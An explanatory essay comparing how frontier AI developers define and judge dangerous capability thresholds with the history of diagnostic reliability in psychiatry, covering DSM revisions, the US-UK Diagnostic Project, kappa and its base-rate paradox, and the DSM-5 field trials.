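# What revisions of psychiatric diagnostic manuals teach about defining dangerous AI capability thresholds

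## What is a capability threshold, and how does it resemble a psychiatric diagnosis?

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an AI model has it. The companies that build the most advanced models set these thresholds in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. The policies cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and AI research that proceeds without people. Evaluators inside or outside a company must then judge whether a particular model fits the description, and they often disagree or cannot tell.

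Psychiatrists have long made a similar judgment when they decide whether a patient fits the written description of a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association has published and revised these descriptions since 1952 in its Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). Researchers have measured how often two clinicians reach the same diagnosis, and have measured it again after committees rewrote the criteria. AI developers began to publish thresholds only in 2023 and have so far produced little evidence of how often two evaluators would agree on whether a model has crossed one.

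### From a written threshold to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven cover elicitation, according to METR, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do.

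OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example of how a written definition leads to a safeguard. It starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely if there is a plausible causal path to the harm, OpenAI can measure the capability involved, and the harm is severe, out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

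A weak evaluation can make a strong model look harmless, so testers try to give the model the tools and computing time that a determined attacker would give it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing the risk. Google DeepMind therefore also sets earlier "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.

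People then have to interpret the test results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

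Finally, each threshold requires safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, the requirement begins during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Astra, an OpenAI model then still in development, went through the whole chain in the summer of 2026. One way to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of capability, based on expert assessments and several days of internal test results. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal activities involving Astra that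 did not yet meet the new requirements. After more testing, its *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

For twenty-five days, the official answer was neither yes nor no, and OpenAI treated the doubt as reason enough to act. Its response was narrower than the word "halt" suggests, since work that met the new security requirements could continue. OpenAI again had to judge for itself whether those requirements met the Critical standard that the text calls for.

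### Three thresholds for the same danger

All three leading American developers have a threshold for help with biological weapons. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies to AI systems "with the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. For systems that meet this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, including automated filters on what users ask and receive, and security controls on the model itself.

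OpenAI sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the same people could do with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind instead uses the term "uplift", meaning how much a model increases a person's success at a harmful task. Its threshold is uplift for actors with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

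The danger is roughly the same in each case, but evaluators have to establish different things. Under Anthropic's text, they must determine how much a person with a certain level of education gains from the model. Google DeepMind's evaluators must also estimate harm in the world, which depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Anterola and colleagues find the same difference in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do and Google DeepMind's describe the consequences. They point out that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold in the version they examined, from February 2026.

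These texts change often. Anthropic's current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and is the ninth since September 2023. Google DeepMind's current version, 3.1, is dated April 17, 2026, and is the newest of four on the company's *Frontier Safety* page. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, the "tracked capability level", for risks that are significant but not severe.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Its thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its framework, version 2. It applied them to Astra in September 2026, after announcing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the plan a rewrite. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges safeguards by stage of a model's life, from research through internal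 use to public release. This differs from organising protection by threshold, because some safeguards apply at a given stage whatever an evaluator has concluded about the model's capabilities.

Anthropic has loosened the link between threshold and safeguard in another way. Its policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It also does not specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, and it acknowledges the drawback of this flexibility, which is that one actor's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

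Lawmakers have begun to expect such policies. In the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies agreed to "set out thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws increasingly require safety frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, are expected to define tiers of risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. The same paper says SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars,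 so a risk can be catastrophic in law but too small for the company's thresholds to address. Companies handle this mismatch in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also handles statutory definitions outside its main policy.

### The manual and two words for its quality

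The American Psychiatric Association published the first DSM in 1952 and the second, DSM-II, in 1968. Both described disorders in short prose passages and left clinicians to decide how closely a patient had to match them. DSM-III, published in 1980, introduced operational criteria, which are explicit rules about signs, counts, durations and exclusions. To meet the criteria for a major depressive episode, a patient needed low mood or a loss of interest, together with at least four of eight listed symptoms, nearly every day for at least two weeks. DSM-III-R (1987), DSM-IV (1994), DSM-IV-TR (2000), DSM-5 (2013) and DSM-5-TR (2022) kept this form. Most AI thresholds in 2026 read more like DSM-II than DSM-III. They use terms such as "significantly help" and "meaningful" without giving a count or duration, although some thresholds for automated AI research do include numbers.

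Psychiatrists judge their criteria by reliability and validity, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same case agree. Suppose two driving examiners test the same hundred learners on different days, without knowing each other's verdicts. If they nearly always agree on who passes, the test has high reliability. Validity is the degree to which a label or test captures what it is meant to capture. If both examiners fail anyone who stalls the engine, and stalling has little to do with causing accidents, the test has low validity. High reliability therefore doesn't prove validity, but low reliability counts against it, because whenever two examiners disagree about a learner, one of them must be wrong.

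### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

A psychiatrist with the DSM and an evaluator with a safety framework each have a text that describes a type of case in general terms, and each must decide whether one particular case belongs to it. Colleagues could take the same text to the same case and come back with another answer. Nobody sees all the evidence. The psychiatrist has an interview and whatever history the patient and family supply, and the evaluator has test results that depend partly on how hard the testers tried. Both have to finish with a yes or a no, although symptoms and capabilities come in degrees. (Psychiatrists can also record a diagnosis as provisional, which is close to what OpenAI did with Astra in August.)

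In both fields, errors in either direction can do harm. A missed diagnosis can leave an ill person untreated, and a mistaken one can lead to needless drugs and stigma. If evaluators miss a dangerous capability, a company may release a model that helps someone build a weapon. If they see one that is not there, the company adds protection it did not need, which can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and reports that stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

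Some differences from psychiatry make the AI evaluator's position worse. Psychiatry has millions of patients, so researchers can have two clinicians examine several hundred of them and calculate how often they agree. A developer releases a handful of major models a year, and OpenAI had placed only one at its Critical level by September 2026. Evaluators can learn very little about how well a threshold is worded from whether they agree about a single model.

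AI companies also have more at stake in their judgments than psychiatrists do. A psychiatrist may gain a little from making a diagnosis, since insurers often pay only for patients who have one, but an AI company that judges its own model is deciding whether to delay its own product. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the April revision with real improvements but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Outsiders are gaining some access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would begin work inside the company. OpenAI describes their task as evaluating alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring, which is different from deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

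American psychiatrists share one manual, whereas each AI company writes its own and is usually the first to apply it. Several company leaders now want something closer to a shared manual. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in late November that companies measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They would agree not to pass a set level until monitoring and security had reached defined milestones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to set capability thresholds and matching safety standards. A shared score would help outsiders check a company's claim, but it would not by itself show how much a model could help someone build a weapon. It might therefore improve reliability more than validity.

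Finally, AI models change much faster than psychiatric disorders. People with depression in 2026 have much in common with people who had it in 1980, so criteria written for one generation of patients can work for the next. An AI threshold may have to be applied to a quite different kind of model within a year of its publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than three years, while the DSM has gone through eight editions and revisions in seventy.

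## How did psychiatrists measure their disagreement?

In the first half of the twentieth century, few psychiatrists checked whether a colleague would have given a patient the same diagnosis. Many followed psychoanalysis, which treated diagnosis as largely irrelevant to the choice of psychotherapy. In *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited*, Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues (2006) searched the literature back to 1900 and found only one reliability study from before the end of the Second World War. That study, from 1938, followed 100 patients discharged from a mental hospital and found that 40% of the diagnoses needed "major revision" a year later. Some of these revisions may have reflected changes in the patients during the year rather than disagreement between psychiatrists.

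### Two psychiatrists, one patient

After the war, psychiatrists had shared lists of labels in the DSM and the World Health Organization's classification, and researchers began to test whether psychiatrists applied the labels in the same way. Aboraya and colleagues collect the results, which were poor. In 1956, pairs of psychiatrists who independently diagnosed 426 state hospital patients agreed on the specific subtype in only about half the cases. In 1961, two psychiatrists who saw the same 90 outpatients about three days apart agreed on 63%. In 1964, ten experienced psychiatrists diagnosed 91 cases, and a second opinion matched the first 57% of the time.

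In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) tried to remove anything that might artificially raise or lower the agreement rate. Pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases, or 81% when both said they were certain. When the researchers let each psychiatrist name an alternative diagnosis and counted any shared diagnosis as a match, agreement rose to 82%. The psychiatrists also rated the depth of each patient's depression on a four-point scale, and their ratings were within one point of each other in 99% of cases.

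Those last two results overstate how well the psychiatrists agreed. When each psychiatrist gives two diagnoses, a pair has four chances to match instead of one. On a four-point scale, two people who pick ratings at random will land within a point of each other 62.5% of the time. Some of the improvement therefore came from an easier test, and the percentage of agreement alone doesn't show how much.

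The same group of researchers also asked why psychiatrists disagreed. In a 1962 study by Ward and colleagues, one experienced psychiatrist interviewed a patient, and a second interviewed the same patient after a rest of a few minutes. The two then met, compared diagnoses and agreed on the reason for any difference. They attributed 62.5% of their disagreements to inadequate diagnostic categories, 32.5% to the psychiatrists and 5% to the patients, who had told the two interviewers different things or behaved differently.

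Reformers later relied heavily on these figures as evidence that better definitions could remove most of the disagreement. The figures are less reliable than they appear. All three percentages are multiples of one fortieth, so they may describe as few as 40 disagreements. The psychiatrists were also judging themselves, which may have made them readier to blame the manual than their own interviews. The share attributed to patients is small partly because the interviews were only a few minutes apart, and few people change much in that time. The causes also overlap, because a vague category leaves more room for two psychiatrists to weigh the same symptom differently.

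Dividing disagreements by cause is still useful for AI thresholds. Two evaluators can disagree because the text is vague, because they tested the model differently, or because the model performed differently from one run to the next. Rewriting the threshold can fix only the first problem. Evaluators could easily copy Ward's method, although it would work better if a third person judged why they disagreed.

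### New York and London

Hospital statistics suggested a disagreement on a much larger scale. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* cites figures from 1961 in which the age-adjusted rate of first admissions for schizophrenia was about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales. For manic-depressive psychosis, England and Wales had nine times the American rate. *Cross-National Study of Diagnosis of the Mental Disorders* (1969) reports that such differences had persisted for years and describes how the attempt to explain them began. The difference in schizophrenia rates would hold a clue to the disorder's causes if Americans really developed it more often, but not if American psychiatrists merely used the diagnosis more often.

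The US-UK Diagnostic Project tested whether the gap between American and English diagnoses came from the patients or from the hospitals' diagnostic habits. Its researchers diagnosed consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English area mental hospital, independently of the hospitals' own diagnoses. They used a semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer covers set topics but can follow up freely. If the hospitals' habits had caused the gap, it should shrink when one team diagnosed everyone.

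Cooper and colleagues (1969) found that the two hospitals differed less in how often each diagnosis was made when the project made the diagnoses than when the hospitals did. Some of the gap remained, and they concluded that the patients differed too. In *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders*, Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1970) then examined samples of patients from public mental hospitals in New York and London. They traced the difference in the ratio of schizophrenia to mood disorders mainly to the hospital staffs. The project published its full account in the book *Psychiatric Diagnosis in New York and London* (1972).

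In another part of the project, psychiatrists all assessed the same patients. Researchers filmed diagnostic interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, and showed the tapes to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two groups disagreed sharply about some patients. The American idea of schizophrenia was much broader, covering part of what British psychiatrists would have regarded as depression, and substantial parts of mania, neurotic illness and personality disorder.

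American psychiatrists had not always diagnosed schizophrenia so broadly. At the New York State Psychiatric Institute, the original diagnosticians found it in 28% of 64 cases from 1932 to 1941 and in 77% of another 64 from 1947 to 1956. When 16 American-trained psychiatrists later rediagnosed both sets of cases, they found it in 42% and 47%. The patients had hardly changed in the judgment of these 16, but the hospital's use of the diagnosis had widened greatly in fifteen years.

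*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026) describes the project as a demonstration of unacceptably low agreement between psychiatrists. That is a fair description of psychiatrists on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but two in the same New York hospital might have agreed quite well, because they had learned the same broad idea of schizophrenia. Similarly, AI evaluators who work for one developer and learn its habits could easily agree among themselves but apply a threshold differently from outsiders. A reliability study that recruited all its evaluators from one company would not detect this difference.

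### Agreement beyond chance

By the 1960s, psychiatry had many studies of diagnostic agreement but no common scale for comparing them. One study reported 54% agreement, another a coefficient of association of 0.714, and a third a 0.57 probability that one diagnostician would repeat another's diagnosis. Spitzer, Cohen and colleagues (1967) listed these examples and also objected that such measures did not account for agreement by chance. They recommended kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen had introduced in 1960.

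Suppose two evaluators separately judge whether each of 40 AI models has crossed a threshold.

| Table A | Evaluator 2: yes | Evaluator 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1: yes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Evaluator 1: no | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 7 | 33 | 40 |

They agree on 34 of the 40 models, so observed agreement is 85%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each evaluator still said yes to seven models but picked the seven blindly. Each would then say yes with probability 7/40, or 0.175, and no with probability 0.825. Both would say yes with probability 0.175 × 0.175, about 3.1%, and both would say no with probability 0.825 × 0.825, about 68.1%. Chance agreement is the sum of these two probabilities, about 71.1%.

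That leaves 28.9 percentage points of agreement that blind picking would not supply. The evaluators achieved 13.9 of those points (85 minus 71.1). Kappa is the share they achieved, 13.9 divided by 28.9, or 0.48. In general:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. A negative kappa means that the evaluators agreed less often than expected by chance.

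### The reanalysis of 1974

In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1974), the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss put six older studies on one scale by recalculating their results as kappas. Across 18 diagnostic categories, the kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss judged reliability "only satisfactory" for three categories: mental deficiency, alcoholism and organic brain syndrome (mental disturbance with a physical cause in the brain). They rated it "no better than fair" for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest.

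Spitzer and Fleiss's explanation followed the 1962 findings. Psychiatrists differed in how they drew out and weighed information, but the weakness and ambiguity of the categories mattered more. For the interviews, Spitzer and Fleiss recommended fixed schedules of topics with explicit definitions of the behaviour to rate. For the categories, they pointed to a group in St. Louis that had written explicit requirements for a small set of diagnoses. Under the St. Louis rules, 20 to 30% of newly admitted inpatients did not meet the requirements for any diagnosis and went into an "undiagnosed" group. A rule can raise agreement partly by leaving awkward cases unclassified, but an evaluator who must decide whether to release an AI model may not have that option.

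In *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (1994), Kirk and Kutchins accept Spitzer and Fleiss's kappa calculations but dispute the labels attached to them. A kappa of 0.52 is not good or bad in itself, and in 1974 there was no convention for interpreting it. The ranges for the labels also overlapped, so a kappa of 0.60 could count as poor, fair or satisfactory. Spitzer and Fleiss could equally have reported that psychiatrists agreed more often than chance would predict in every category in every study. Kirk and Kutchins also note that Spitzer stood to gain from a negative verdict, because he was developing the proposed remedies himself. At about this time, he became head of the task force that would write DSM-III.

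Later benchmarks did not settle how to judge a kappa. The philosopher Rachel Cooper compares several in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* (2014). By her reading, Spitzer and Fleiss called kappas under 0.5 poor and gave no source for their standard. In 1977, Landis and Koch called kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". A 2003 textbook with Fleiss as first author called those from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good". The evaluators' kappa of 0.48 in Table A would therefore be poor, moderate, or fair to good, depending on the benchmark.

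Rachel Cooper doubts that one standard of agreement could suit every use. If two possible diagnoses lead to the same treatment, confusing them does little harm. Where a wrong label can hurt someone, she would require a higher kappa or, failing that, routine second and third opinions. By that test, capability thresholds would need high agreement, because a wrong classification could do serious harm. She also points out that kappa is hard to interpret. Most people can say whether they'd accept a 50% chance that a second doctor would confirm their schizophrenia diagnosis, but hardly anyone has a view on a kappa of 0.6, so after 1974 ordinary clinicians found it harder to join the debate about their own work.

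### When nearly every answer is no

Kappa also has a problem that matters more for AI than it did for psychiatry. Suppose the two evaluators judge another 40 models, and fewer of these seem dangerous.

| Table B | Evaluator 2: yes | Evaluator 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1: yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Evaluator 1: no | 3 | 33 | 36 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

They again disagree about six models, so observed agreement is still 85%. But each now says yes to only 10% of the models. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say no 81% of the time and both say yes 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa falls to (85 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.17.

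In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called it a paradox that two judges can agree on a large majority of cases and still receive a very low kappa because one answer is much more common than the other. The base rate, meaning the share of cases to which the label truly applies, can by itself change kappa. Suppose that each evaluator gives the right answer 92% of the time, whether or not a model is truly over the line, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree about 85% of the time whatever the base rate. The expected results for 40 models are very close to Table A if 10% of the models are truly over the line, and very close to Table B if only 2% are. Kappa is near 0.48 in the first case and near 0.17 in the second, even though the evaluators are equally accurate in both.

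Even specialists can explain kappa unclearly. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, a 2013 editorial in a leading psychiatric journal, uses the example of an illness that "appears in 10% of a clinic's patients" and gives a kappa of 0.46 if two colleagues agree on the diagnosis 85% of the time. A reader who assumes that each colleague diagnoses the illness in 10% of the patients will get 0.17, as in Table B. The figure of 0.46 is right if 10% of patients truly have the illness and each colleague is correct 92% of the time, because false positives then raise the share of patients each one diagnoses to about 16%.

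The low kappa in Table B can be unfair as a grade for the evaluators' skill, because it also depends on how rare the thing they are looking for is. It is a better guide to how far their verdicts can be trusted. With 92% accuracy and a 2% base rate, about four in five of the yeses are false alarms. With a 10% base rate, fewer than half are. A company that has to act on a yes should trust it less when the base rate is 2%, and kappa is correspondingly lower.

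Statisticians have offered two main ways to address the problem. In a 1990 companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positives and on negatives separately. Agreement on positives is twice the number of joint yeses, divided by the total number of yeses that the two evaluators gave. This is 8 out of 14, or 57%, in Table A and 2 out of 8, or 25%, in Table B. Agreement on negatives, calculated the same way from the noes, is 91% in Table A and 92% in Table B. Even a reader without training can see from these figures that the evaluators agree about dangerous models much less often than about safe ones.

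Kilem Gwet instead replaced the chance correction. Kappa treats every verdict as a possible guess, whereas Gwet's coefficient, AC1, assumes that judges guess on only some cases, so fewer matches occur by chance. For two categories, its chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes verdicts. This never exceeds 50%, and it shrinks as yes verdicts become rare. AC1 is 0.79 for Table A and 0.82 for Table B.

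AC1 solves the paradox as Feinstein and Cicchetti stated it, since high agreement produces a high score. For a capability threshold, it seems to me the wrong fix, because it hides the failure that a safety evaluator most needs to find.

In a third hypothetical set of 40 models, the two evaluators never flag the same model. Each flags three, and neither flags the other 34.

| | Table A | Table B | No joint yes |
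|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement (kappa) | 71.1% | 82% | 86.1% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Agreement on positives | 57% | 25% | 0% |
| Agreement on negatives | 91% | 92% | 92% |

AC1 rises from left to right while agreement about dangerous models falls to zero. Agreement on positives is the most informative measure for a safety decision, but with so few yeses, a single changed rating can shift both it and kappa substantially. If one evaluator in Table B changed a single no to a yes, turning a disagreement into a joint yes, kappa would rise from 0.17 to 0.38.

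Feinstein and Cicchetti described another oddity, which bears on the New York and London problem. Suppose all six disagreements in Table A ran the same way, so that one evaluator said yes to ten models and the other to only four of those ten. The first evaluator plainly says yes more readily, yet observed agreement stays at 85% and kappa rises slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50. Readers couldn't tell from either number that the evaluators were drawing the line in different places. They would also need each evaluator's count of yeses.

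Raw agreement gives the most flattering picture of reliability when nearly every model is below the threshold. An evaluator who cleared all 40 models without testing any would agree 90% of the time with a colleague who flagged four, but their kappa would be 0. Their raw agreement would still be higher than that of the pair in Table B, who did test the models.

If no model has yet crossed a threshold, two evaluators may have answered "no" for every model. Observed agreement and chance agreement are then both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The evaluators could agree like this for years without showing whether they would agree about the first model that did cross the threshold.

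## Did written criteria make diagnosticians agree?

Psychiatrists already had some explicit rules to try when Spitzer and Fleiss recommended such rules in 1974. The St. Louis group had published its requirements in 1972, and they became known as the Feighner criteria after the paper's first author, John Feighner. Spitzer and two colleagues extended the approach in their Research Diagnostic Criteria of 1978. Both sets were for researchers, who needed to be sure they were studying similar patients.

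Early results were uneven. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* lists kappas from a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, one of several from this period that used criteria and structured interviews. The kappa for anxiety disorders was 0.76, compared with 0.45 in the older studies that Spitzer and Fleiss had pooled. For schizophrenia, the diagnosis on which psychiatrists in New York and London had disagreed, it was 0.58, compared with 0.57. The criteria seemed to improve agreement greatly for anxiety disorders but not for schizophrenia.

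### The DSM-III trials

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) tested draft criteria for DSM-III on patients in ordinary clinics before it published the manual. *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported on the first 281 adults. Some pairs of clinicians interviewed a patient together, and others interviewed the patient separately. For the main mental disorders, which DSM-III placed on "axis I", agreement (kappa) was 0.78 for joint interviews and 0.66 for separate ones. For axis II, which held personality disorders and specific developmental disorders, the figures were 0.61 and 0.54.

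Spitzer, Forman and Nee concluded that agreement was generally higher than in earlier studies. They offered four possible reasons: the new classification, the separation of axis I from axis II, the fuller descriptions of each disorder, and the criteria. Because they compared their results with older studies of different patients, they couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

Kirk and Kutchins, who had disputed the gloomy verdict of 1974, also argued that reformers had oversold the success of DSM-III. Much of the best evidence for this came later, from the people who ran the DSM-5 trials. In 2012 the statistician Helena Chmura Kraemer and her colleagues went back over the DSM-III figures in a reply printed with *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter by Spitzer, Janet Williams and Jean Endicott. Only three diagnoses or groups of diagnoses seemed to have 25 or more cases, with kappas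 of 0.54, 0.59 and 0.65. Four perfect kappas of 1.00 each came from three patients or fewer. Clinicians had picked which patients to evaluate, and the organisers had simply trusted them to work independently and report every result. Kraemer's group pointed out that such arrangements tend to inflate kappa. (Their own later report describes the DSM-III sample as random, which is hard to square with clinicians choosing the patients.)

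The trials also reported agreement on groups of disorders, which counts two clinicians as agreeing if they both diagnose a mood disorder, even if they disagree about which one. Reed, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses*, call the DSM-III figures "likely inflated" for this reason.

These faults leave the size of the improvement in doubt. The three kappas based on a reasonable number of patients all exceed the 1974 mean of 0.52, but one exceeds it by only 0.02. In their letter, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott still defended the figure of 0.66 as proof of what clinicians could achieve in real practice.

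### Eleven sites and 2,246 patients

The DSM-IV trials of the early 1990s can't show conclusively whether written criteria made diagnosticians agree, because they were mainly designed to find out how many patients would receive each diagnosis under competing sets of criteria. They used selected patients and structured research interviews, and when they measured reliability, the second clinician often watched a videotape. For DSM-5, the APA went back to ordinary patients and made the test much harder.

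*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design of the trials. The APA chose eleven academic centres, seven for adults and four for children, from 49 applicants. In total, 279 clinicians assessed 2,246 patients. More than 86% of the patients had two diagnostic interviews, between four hours and two weeks apart, with different clinicians who were assigned at random and unaware of any earlier diagnosis. The gap was meant to be long enough to keep the two judgments independent and short enough that few patients would fall ill or recover in between. Clinicians interviewed in their usual way and then recorded on a computer checklist which criteria the patient met.

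The organisers wanted a standard error below 0.1 for each kappa. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new patients. Rare disorders require large random samples to meet this target. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder, researchers need about 28 patients who have it, which means a random sample of 560. The organisers instead recruited extra patients who seemed likely to have the rarer disorders, then weighted the results to match the clinic's mix of patients. Even so, eight diagnoses had too few patients at every site for a precise estimate.

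Regier, Narrow and colleagues reported usable kappas for 23 diagnoses in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). They called five "very good" (0.60 to 0.79), nine "good" (0.40 to 0.59), six "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) and three "unacceptable" (below 0.20).

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | 95% interval | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.75, 0.80 |
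| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 | 0.75, 0.34 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.76, 0.18 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | one site |
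| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 0.19, −0.04 |

Each kappa can be converted, using the share of patients with the diagnosis, into the chance that a patient diagnosed by one clinician would get the same diagnosis from a second. At the Houston site, that chance was about 82% for PTSD and about 52% for major depression. Clinicians there diagnosed depression in 36% of all patients, so a first diagnosis of depression raised the chance of a second only from 36% to about 52%.

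A low base rate can lower kappa, but it doesn't explain this result, because depression was common in Houston. In Toronto, borderline personality disorder had a kappa of 0.75 even though only about 4% of the clinic's patients had it.

Regier and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to patients with several disorders at once. One clinician might find that a patient meets the full criteria for PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety. Another might decide that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They then agree about PTSD and disagree about the other diagnoses, which is roughly the pattern in Houston. DSM-III had partly hidden the problem with a strict hierarchy, in which a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or major depression ruled out those ranked below it. Later editions removed many of these exclusions because they discarded useful information about patients.

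Changes in the patients between visits probably played a smaller part. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* notes that when adult patients rated their own depression twice, the two ratings agreed at above 0.6 on a measure similar to kappa. Patients apparently rated their own low mood more consistently than clinicians judged whether it amounted to a disorder, although rating a symptom is easier than making a diagnosis.

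Agreement varied widely between sites as well as between disorders. The kappa for mild neurocognitive disorder was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles, although both used the same criteria and protocol. For disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for severely irritable children, the kappa was 0.49 at a site that drew mainly on inpatients, and 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites that drew mainly on outpatients. Regier and colleagues suggest that clinicians recognise the disorder more reliably when it is severe and they can observe the child over time. If so, the same criteria will appear more reliable in a trial with many obvious cases than in one with many borderline cases.

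### How much agreement is enough?

Before the DSM-5 results came out, Kraemer and four colleagues published a commentary on what to expect. All five also helped write the report of those results. They thought a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". A realistic goal was 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They based this scale on other branches of medicine, where doctors who examine the same patient separately often disagree. Kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for judging anaemia from the inside of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

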